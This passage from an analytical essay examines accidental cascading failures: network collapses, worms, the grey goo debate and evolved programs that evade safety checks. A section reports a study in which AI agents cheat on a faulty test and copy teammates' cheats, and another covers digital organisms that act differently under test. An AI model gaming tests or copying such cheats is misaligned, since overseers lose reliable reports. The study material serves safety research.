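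Staff restarted the nodes in their own building. The nodes worked well until they rejoined the network and their neighbours sent them the bad messages again. Restarting every node together would have ended the collapse immediately, but the staff had no quick way to do that. Removing the source, node 50, would not have helped because it was already off the network.

Within an hour, the staff found a remedy, which was to patch every node to ignore messages from node 50. Sending out such a patch normally took minutes, but this time it took hours because most nodes were unattended and the staff could reach them only over the collapsed network.

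Several safeguards had failed even though nothing was trying to get past them. Each message carried a checksum, a number computed from its contents that reveals accidental changes, but the nodes did not check their stored tables often enough to catch the lost bits. The hardware could detect a lost bit in memory, but the operators had turned that feature off because it raised too many false alarms and halted the machines. The designers had also limited how many messages a node could originate, which did not help because the nodes were forwarding old ones.

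Nobody intended the failure, at the start or later. It kept going because a node that had just accepted one bad message could still accept the next, whereas a worm dies out when it runs short of new machines to infect.

### The AT&T collapse of January 1990

AT&T's long-distance telephone network had 114 large switches, the computers that route calls between cities. On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset some equipment, and sent the other switches a message to hold their traffic. All of this was normal. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints an account of what went wrong next from Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development.

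In mid-December, AT&T had installed new software on all the switches to make recovery faster. Before that, a recovered switch sent a message that it was working again. With the new software, it started sending calls without such a message, and each receiving switch updated its records when the first call arrived. If a second call came from the same switch during the update, a bug disrupted the receiving switch's processor, and the switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.

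The shutdown spread the problem anyway. The switch reset itself within seconds and started sending calls again, and those calls crashed other switches in the same way. BTW Media reports that two calls a hundredth of a second apart could trigger a crash. Each switch had a duplicate processor, but it gave little protection against the bug because it ran the same software and, according to BTW Media, received the same pattern of messages, so it could fail in the same way.

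*All Circuits are Busy Now* attributes the failure to a single line in a C program, a "break" command in an "if" clause nested inside a "switch" clause. In C, that command exits the whole "switch" clause, not just the "if", so a program can skip steps its author meant it to take.

The bug had been in place for a month without causing a collapse. A rough model shows why it could be harmless at one level of traffic and disastrous at another. Suppose a recovered switch sends calls at random to each of the 113 others, at an average rate of λ calls a second to each, and that any two calls within a hundredth of a second cause a crash. The average number of switches that one recovery crashes is then

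R = 113 × (1 − e^(−0.01λ)).

At 10 calls a second, R is about 11. At half a call a second, it is about 0.6, and the failure dies out even though every switch still has the bug. The real network was more complicated, because some switches would already have been down when the calls arrived. But AT&T ended the collapse by reducing the number of messages between switches until they could all recover, which fits the model.

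The trouble ended at about 11:30 that night, roughly nine hours after it began. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (1990) reports that customers dialled 148 million calls that day and 83 million went through. As on the ARPANET, nobody intended harm, and a machine that recovered could fail again. After later failures at two regional companies, federal regulators planned to ask telephone companies for safeguards to keep a failure in one part of a network from reaching the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

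### The air-traffic ground stop of November 2026

The failure that stopped departing flights across the United States on 13 November 2026 also involved a flood of messages between machines. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications network, was moving a circuit from copper to fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that about 1,000 connection attempts then hit the network every four to five seconds, making radar and radio links unstable.

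The instability reached 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, says the instability began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights but cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) gives a broader figure of more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers.

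L3Harris (2026) attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic across a network. It says that the change from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and that it has asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software.

The FAA puts more of the blame on the installation. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports testimony to Congress by the agency's head, Bryan Bedford. Technicians had tried to install the new router on 21 October and failed. On 13 November, they again had trouble configuring it, this time because of a flaw in the fibre line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". According to Bedford, this set off a cascade on a backup copper line. Controllers had trouble at times with both their primary and backup links.

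Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went further the next day, blaming L3Harris for misconfiguring the router and monitoring the network poorly, while conceding that the FAA's own oversight had fallen short, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which said it would cooperate.

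Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, denies that the device failed. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes the company as saying that the device performed exactly as L3Harris had configured it. The company also says that L3Harris's request for new software concerns another manufacturer's router.

These accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Two devices can be incompatible without anyone noticing until someone configures one of them in an unusual way. Bedford also told Congress that the network had a design flaw, which neither the FAA nor L3Harris noticed until three elements combined. That is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident, and it would explain why 68 similar devices had caused no trouble. Both sides have an interest in their own version, since L3Harris has a contract worth at least $1.7 billion and the FAA is responsible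 for supervising it.

The ground stop may have been a runaway process rather than a self-propagating failure. Bedford said that the flood "propagated and cascaded", but that may only mean the messages travelled a long way. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where another recently installed router had misbehaved. On the ARPANET, by contrast, the trouble continued even with its source switched off. The simplest reading of the public evidence is that two sites kept producing a flood that disrupted equipment across the country, without turning the affected routers into new sources.

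The FAA disabled the relevant function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no public announcement by 2 December that installations had resumed, and L3Harris had not said that the new software had arrived.

### Worms that outran or outlived their makers

Someone has to write and release a worm, but it may then spread without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on 2 November 1988 to show how poor the internet's security was. It got into Unix computers by exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs, by guessing passwords, and by logging in from other computers that they accepted without a password. It destroyed no files, and Morris had tried to make it use little computing time so that nobody would notice it.

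To stop copies from piling up, the worm checked whether a computer already had one. An administrator could have kept the worm out by setting up a computer to answer yes falsely, so Morris made the worm ignore the answer one time in seven. A computer that the worm reached 70 times would get about ten extra copies. Morris expected routine shutdowns to clear them, but he badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer. Computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed within hours. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, but this was little more than a guess.

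Morris soon wanted to stop the worm, and a friend at Harvard helped him send an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The spread ended over the next few days, as programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and circulated fixes. Many sites had disconnected themselves in the meantime, which protected them but also delayed the fixes. Morris could not stop the worm even though it took hours to spread, compared with minutes for the later Slammer worm.

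Other worms keep spreading after their makers lose interest. PlugX is a spying tool that several Chinese hacking groups have used since about 2008. Around 2020, one group added a function that copies it onto USB drives. The worm hides a drive's files behind a shortcut. Clicking the shortcut infects the computer, which then infects the next drive. Copies of this version contacted a single internet address for orders, which the group abandoned at some point.

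In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took control of that address for $7. Copies of the worm contacted it from between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses every day, and from about 2.5 million over six months. The number of infected computers could be higher or lower, because several computers can share an address and one computer can use many. The steady daily count is also weak evidence about R. New infections might have been replacing old ones, or the same computers might have stayed infected because nobody had cleaned them.

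PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. The French authorities began using it in 2024, and by January 2025 the FBI had used it, with court approval, to clean about 4,200 computers in the United States. These cleanups reduced infections but could not end the spread, because the command does not reach offline computers or unplugged USB drives. Similarly, Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, was still on roughly a million machines six years after defenders had cut off its makers' access to it.

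The makers of PlugX created it deliberately, but it now spreads without their involvement, through people who are only trying to open their files. An abandoned worm can still acquire a new operator. Anyone else who had paid for the address that infected computers contacted could have sent commands to all of them.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Failures can also spread through teams of AI agents, because agents read each other's work and build on it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, using 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents. That total counts each agent once for every round it played, and about four-fifths of it comes from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

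Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

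Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents not given it.

Seeing a cheat made agents much more likely to cheat. In one experiment, Vaid planted records of teammates' work that differed in how many accepted cheats they contained. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when the record contained none. The share was 86% instead of 9% for gpt-4.1, and 58% instead of 17% for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model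 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

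Copying probably doesn't explain all of that rise. Each network had 191 agents whose behaviour was not fixed in advance, so 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Most of the first cheaters had therefore probably not seen a cheat. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test also led agents to cheat. Of the agents who saw six such failures, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The faulty test could therefore start cheating in many places at once, so the gap between 44% and 2% is hard to interpret as a rate of infection. The planted records are better evidence that cheating spreads, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

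The spread also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, even though each network had a planted cheater. A reproduction number measured on one problem could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Cheats spread even when they were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would work better.

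Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, especially before a cheat had been accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

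Replacing an agent can also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. But the fresh agents also had an empty record. If the old record had still been there, replacing one agent might have helped as little as restarting one ARPANET node.

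### Does copying a neighbour require a goal?

Machines can pass on a failure without having a goal, as the ARPANET's nodes did by comparing two numbers. Cheating is a harder case because the agents did more than forward something. In the experiment Vaid reports, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, by showing that the rule does not really apply. It may also supply a method, by showing working code for a test that no honest program can pass. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although they could still see the method. But most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, which permission alone cannot explain.

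On the deflationary view, an agent can pick up a method without having a goal, because a cheat in the record makes another cheat a more likely continuation of the text. Responding to permission looks more like pursuing an outcome. Kenton and colleagues propose testing for a goal by asking whether the agent would act differently if it learned that its actions had different effects, and agents did cheat more after learning that cheats were accepted. But people also break rules more readily when others have got away with it, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce that pattern without having a goal. An experiment could keep the accepted cheat in the record and tell some agents that passing the faulty test would now make their code fail. If those agents stopped cheating, that would be much better evidence of a goal.

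The cheat could spread without any agent trying to make others cheat. When Vaid had the cheater recommend the cheat in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message, so the shared record was enough to spread it. This is a problem for the argument that accidents stay bounded, which assumes that nothing is searching for a gap in the barriers. One agent may have to search for a way past a test, but every agent that later reads the record can use what it found.

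## Could a self-replicating machine arise by accident? The grey goo debate

Computer worms and message floods can spread only through machines that people have already built and connected. A machine that could build copies of itself from plants and soil could use the whole living world as raw material. If such a machine could arise by accident, an accident could reach civilizational scale without anything directing it.

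The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this possibility widely known in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes *assemblers*, proposed molecular-scale machines that would build things by bringing reactive molecules together in exact positions. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a *replicator*, and Drexler warned that some replicators might outcompete life. Artificial plants could crowd out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. The machines need not be grey or gooey, but the name reflects the idea that they could displace all other life and still be less interesting than a weed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the worry to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

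The grey goo debate reached a much larger public in April 2000, when Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangers because they can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had spent much of his career on computer networks, where he thought runaway copying could at worst take down a network. He expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

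Joy also wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". People sometimes attribute this phrase to Drexler, who warned more vaguely that we "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, responded within weeks. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, first calculated how fast replicators could grow if nothing held them back. He assumed that the smallest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23% of that is carbon. Since the machines would be made mostly of carbon, they could reach a total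 of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. If every new part went to work as soon as it was finished, a single machine's descendants would reach that mass in

100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or just over two hours.

Distance and scarce materials would both slow self-replicating machines down. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million points spread evenly over the Earth. An accident would normally start in one place, so the very fast scenarios would require someone to distribute the machines on purpose. The designs of the time also used so much sulphur that waiting for it could have made copying up to 41 times slower, though other designs might need less.

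Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit on speed. He estimated that turning living matter into machinery would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram built. The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets hotter. If E is the heat released in the replicators' last doubling, in joules, and T is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins, that doubling takes at least

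E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates at temperature T, and the second is the power it receives from the sun. The difference is the power the replicators can add without raising the temperature above T. Freitas left out the greenhouse effect, so the Earth in his calculation starts at 8°C.

| Average surface temperature | Minimum time for the last doubling |
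|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | about 7 weeks |
| 100°C | about 2 weeks |

Replicators could therefore be fast or hard to notice, but not both. Freitas thought that warming of about 4°C (the first row) was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists, and that 20 months was plenty of time to mount a defence. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be detected sooner. Much slower ones would have to compete with regrowth, which he estimated could replace 0.4% to 10% of the world's living matter each year.

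The early stages would still be very fast. If the replicators could heat the Earth to no more than 27°C, they would multiply at full speed until they weighed about 50 million tonnes. By then they would have converted only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take around seven months. Nearly all the time available for a response would come before much of the biosphere had been converted.

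In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities. The 20-month figure looks too long, however. At 4°C of warming, the Earth would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, or about 5 × 10²³ joules over 20 months. But Freitas also calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. If the replicators got their energy from what they ate, and half the biosphere was left when the last doubling began, they would have about 5 × 10²² joules to release. At the same temperature, the last doubling could then take as little as two months, which would still give some warning.

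The limit also depends on the assumption that assembly releases 100 megajoules of heat. Drexler has argued that it could in theory release a thousandth as much, and the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also doubted that early nanotechnology would be much more efficient than living things, which after billions of years of evolution use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

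Heat would be a poor sign of what Freitas called *grey dust*, airborne replicators that run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. Sunlight ends up as heat whether or not a machine uses it first. People would notice the sky getting darker. In his worst case, which ignores the time needed to spread around the world, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after nearly two days and all of it about three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that sensitive dust monitors would give an earlier warning. He proposed stationing defensive robots at a million sites to sweep the air with fine nets.

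Joy thought any such shield was too dangerous to deploy, according to Freitas and Merkle. The proposed robots could not copy themselves, so a fault in one could not multiply. But if they all had the same design, a single mistake could affect all of them at once.

Most of these numbers are more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. Freitas's hardest case is a weapon that multiplies quietly and starts to destroy only once there is enough of it. Accidental replicators would not be designed to delay like this, so they would probably multiply as fast as they could and heat up their surroundings. Freitas wanted infrared satellites to watch the whole surface of the Earth, and these would have a good chance of detecting the hot spot while it was still local.

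### Are such machines possible?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 article that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". He gave two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once, but its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and not come off where the assembler was meant to put it.

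Drexler answered in an open letter, which became the first of four letters in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in a chemistry magazine. He called the fingers a straw man. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need only their bonds to neighbouring atoms to hold them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

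Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but argued that known enzymes work only in water, where nothing can make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. Assemblers that depend on enzymes would have many of the weaknesses and limits of living things, while assemblers that work without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody has discovered. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

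Drexler replied that the factories he had in mind would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together one pair at a time. Molecules that should not react would never meet, which would prevent most of the unwanted reactions that occur in a liquid. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

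The main question is how many reactions a machine can control by position alone, and only experiments can answer it. Smalley's objection about fingers did not apply to Drexler's proposal, which did not include any. But Smalley was right to ask how the chemistry would work, and Drexler had calculations but no working device. Smalley also worried that frightening stories would make nanotechnology lose public support, while Drexler thought that false reassurance would lead to a worse backlash later.

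Even if Smalley was right, his argument covers only one kind of replicator. Freitas and Merkle point out that he objected to building things by mechanical positioning, not to self-replication, which bacteria already do in water. His dilemma leaves open the possibility of a limited, water-based, living replicator.

### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler's last letter to Smalley also mentioned that his factories would contain no swarms of roaming nanobots. Drexler and Chris Phoenix developed this point in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (*Nanotechnology*, June 2004), which argued that nanotechnology could be just as productive without any machine that can survive on its own.

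Their alternative is a *nanofactory*, a machine that might sit on a desk. It could make the parts for a second nanofactory, the two could make two more, and after 20 rounds there would be over a million, which is the exponential growth in the paper's title. But each factory would stay where somebody put it, and it would stop if it lost its supply of power, purified chemicals or outside instructions. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release about the paper, Drexler explained that early designs had followed biology and that later ones did not need to. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, added that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient, so manufacturers would have little reason to build the dangerous kind.

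To become grey goo, a nanofactory would have to be small and mobile, find raw materials outdoors, break down thousands of different natural substances, extract energy from them, survive sunlight and weather, and carry complete instructions for building itself. A design error can easily break a machine, but it's very unlikely to add a working system for digesting natural materials. Suppose a machine lacks six of these functions, and the chance of an error supplying any one of them is as high as one in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all six is one in 10¹⁸.

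Freitas had reached a similar conclusion in 2000. He judged that replicators able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident" and would take a long, deliberate effort. But he thought they might also come from experiments meant to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. Selection can build up functions one at a time, so the one-in-10¹⁸ calculation does not apply to evolved designs. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on such experiments in hardware, but not in software simulations.

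Another gap in the argument is that engineers might add most of the functions on purpose. Suppose a company builds tiny machines to clean up oil spills, which have to move around outdoors, find oil, break it down and run on the energy in it. If the company then decides it would be cheaper to have the machines make more of themselves at sea, an accident only has to break the mechanism that makes them stop, rather than supply all six functions. Phoenix and Drexler proposed prohibiting anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, even though they thought one would be difficult to build. They were more worried about an arms race in nanotechnology weapons that don't replicate.

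A month later, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It gave priority to a nearer problem, the uncertain effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. That priority was reasonable in 2004, but the finding about nanomachines was a judgement about what people were likely to build, and it gives no physical reason why they could not build such machines later.

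### When the surroundings supply the missing parts

The debate suggests that we can assess whether other technologies could replicate by accident by comparing how many of the necessary parts somebody must design into them with how many their surroundings already supply. A biological virus can be extremely simple because the cells it infects contain the machinery for copying it, whereas grey goo would have to contain all its own machinery.

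The answer also depends on how uniform the surroundings are. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that consumed a single energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt. A machine that consumes only asphalt needs far less equipment than one that consumes everything, and vehicles would carry it between roads. But it would have much less to consume, since he estimated that all the asphalt in the world's roads weighs about 0.6% as much as the world's living matter.

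Software runs in an environment that already supplies nearly everything replication requires. Every computer can copy a file exactly, networks carry the copy to other computers, and millions of those run the same operating system and can execute the same instructions. The status message that brought down the ARPANET contained no instructions for copying itself, but the nodes copied it as part of their normal work, and a few lost bits were enough to keep them copying it. The argument that nobody would add so many functions by mistake is weak for software, because engineers have already added them for good reasons.

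AI agents that can start other agents are a further step toward accidental self-replication. Suppose a company tells an agent to split any large job between two helpers and to give each helper the same instruction. If the agents never judge a job small enough to do themselves, the twentieth round alone adds more than a million agents, even though nobody designed them to replicate and they have no goal of multiplying. A limit on the number of agents per account would stop this almost at once. To spread beyond the account, the agents would also need passwords to other people's computers or money to rent new ones. A company that gives its agents a payment card and broad access supplies some of what they need.

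How easily something replicates by accident is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A runaway program uses up computing power, and people can switch off the computers, though doing so is disruptive. Grey goo would use up the biosphere, but it is very hard to make. Joy's reassurance about networks is less convincing now that hospitals, banks and air traffic control depend on them. He was still right that copying inside computers does physical damage only through whatever the computers control.

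Mirror bacteria, a single-celled form of mirror life, would be physical and able to reproduce from the start. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might also escape many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try. Whether mirror bacteria would spread in the wild depends on how well they could feed there, which nobody can safely test by releasing some. The reassuring argument about grey goo does not apply to them, because an accident would not have to add any missing function, and one laboratory leak might be enough to start their spread.

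## Selection can defeat barriers without any intention

Freitas wanted to ban experiments that let self-copying hardware evolve, because selection can build up dangerous functions one at a time. Selection can also produce ways past a safeguard, which challenges the premise that nothing in an accident searches for gaps in its barriers.

### Why a barrier favours whatever it misses

For evolution to occur, something has to make copies, the copies have to differ in ways that they pass on, and some versions have to leave more copies than others. None of this requires foresight or a goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution will occur wherever these conditions hold, in living cells or inside a computer.

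A barrier can create the differences in survival that drive selection. An antibiotic, for example, kills most of the bacteria it reaches, and any that resist it then multiply with less competition.

Suppose a computer holds a large population of self-copying programs, and one in a million has a quirk that hides it from a safety check. In each generation, the check removes 90% of the other programs, and the survivors multiply until the population returns to its original size. The ratio of hidden programs to visible ones rises tenfold each generation, so hidden programs make up half of the population after six generations and 99% after eight. If the check removed only 10% of the visible programs, reaching half would take about 130 generations. A stricter check therefore fails sooner, unless no variant can get past it.

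Progress also accumulates under selection, as it did for the intruder in the earlier example who got past three barriers one at a time. Programs that survive one check pass on whatever got them through it, and their descendants vary from that starting point.

### Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

The clearest case comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University. He worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks could run their code faster, so they replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, separately from the benefits of faster replication, so he tried to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate.

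Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to climb.

This happened because the test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The system measured no increase in their replication rate, so it kept them, and they replicated faster than their parents once back in the normal environment.

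Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Since the system tested only new mutants, an organism that passed once could make exact copies of itself without another test.

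Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that was about to replicate faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer survive by behaving differently when tested, because he was now measuring the behaviour he wanted to prevent.

Lehman and colleagues chose this story and 31 others from 90 submissions by the researchers involved. The collection is good evidence that selection can defeat a safety test, but it can't show how often this happens, because the editors were looking for surprises.

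Several of the other stories also involve safeguards. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by evolving new versions and favouring those that pass the most tests. In one project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none. In another, a program scored well if its output was close to the contents of certain target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every candidate in the population.

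Selection can also undo a physical restriction. Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily. Some evolved movements instead struck the box at the right angle to force the gripper open, after which the arm held the box firmly and could carry it.

An evolved program can damage other programs too. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their records of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. The winning player had no information about its opponents' memory, and made such moves because earlier versions that made them had won more often.

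### Parasites in Tierra

Ofria's organisms evolved against a test that a person had designed, but in Tierra, a simulated world built by the biologist Thomas Ray, programs evolved defences against each other and then ways around those defences. Ray started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Random mutations changed the copies, and when memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

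Each program could write only to its own block of memory, but it could read and run the code of others. A program located its copying routine by looking for a short marker, and a change to one bit could turn that marker into the one for the end of the program. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, which the memory protection allowed. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took minutes on Ray's larger computers.

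Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to parasites, and they dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Occasionally parasites of 51 instructions broke through. Ray tested 15 varieties of these against one of the immune programs, and only one managed to invade. Random copying errors had produced these varieties, without an engineer trying to defeat the defence.

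Parasites would probably have emerged under designs other than Ray's too. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. In Tierra, the rule against writing to other programs' memory worked as intended, but it didn't stop the parasites because they needed only the access that Ray had allowed.

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues showed in *Computational Life* (2024) that copying can also begin by accident. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program in a very simple language. The computer repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran the result as one program and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing scored or rewarded them. Stable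 self-replicators appeared in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

The paper credited these replicators mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, found that chance alone can produce them at least as quickly. The original system went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Purely random strings took 29 million, but only 450,000 when each byte had an even chance of being a working instruction. Interactions between programs mattered after a replicator appeared, because it could take over the population only by overwriting other programs.

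As with grey goo, replication depends a lot on what the surroundings supply. The language had a built-in instruction for copying a byte, so a short program could copy itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise in another language, SUBLEQ, in which even the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer.

### Why these populations stayed where they were

None of these populations spread to other computers. Ray designed Tierra to prevent this because he worried that evolving programs in a real computer's machine code could produce viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing. His organisms ran only on a simulated computer, and the real computer treated them as data. None of their instructions could act on anything outside the simulation, so selection had no partly successful escapes to build on.

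Ray also noted that almost any random change to ordinary computer code stops the program from working. Computer viruses and worms copied themselves but, he wrote, fortunately did not evolve. To get any evolution, he had to design a language that was more tolerant of random changes.

Selection also usually needs many attempts. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that took 5,000 generations to evolve. It distinguished two signals, but it relied on quirks of one chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature. A way past a barrier that evolves in one setting may not work in another.

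Selection cannot deliberately accept a loss now for a gain later, as a planner can. In one digital system, organisms that could evolve their own mutation rate reduced it to zero. This helped in the short run, because most mutations are harmful, but it ended their ability to adapt. Setbacks are not always fatal, though. In another experiment, about half of the populations evolved a complex logical function, and in two cases the path to it included a mutation that halved the organism's fitness.

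The researchers could also inspect every organism, change the rules or switch off the computer, and they had time to try again when a first remedy failed. Ofria needed three versions of his safeguard. These cases show that selection can get past a barrier, but in none of them did selection turn an accident into a disaster.

### Does deployed AI evolve?

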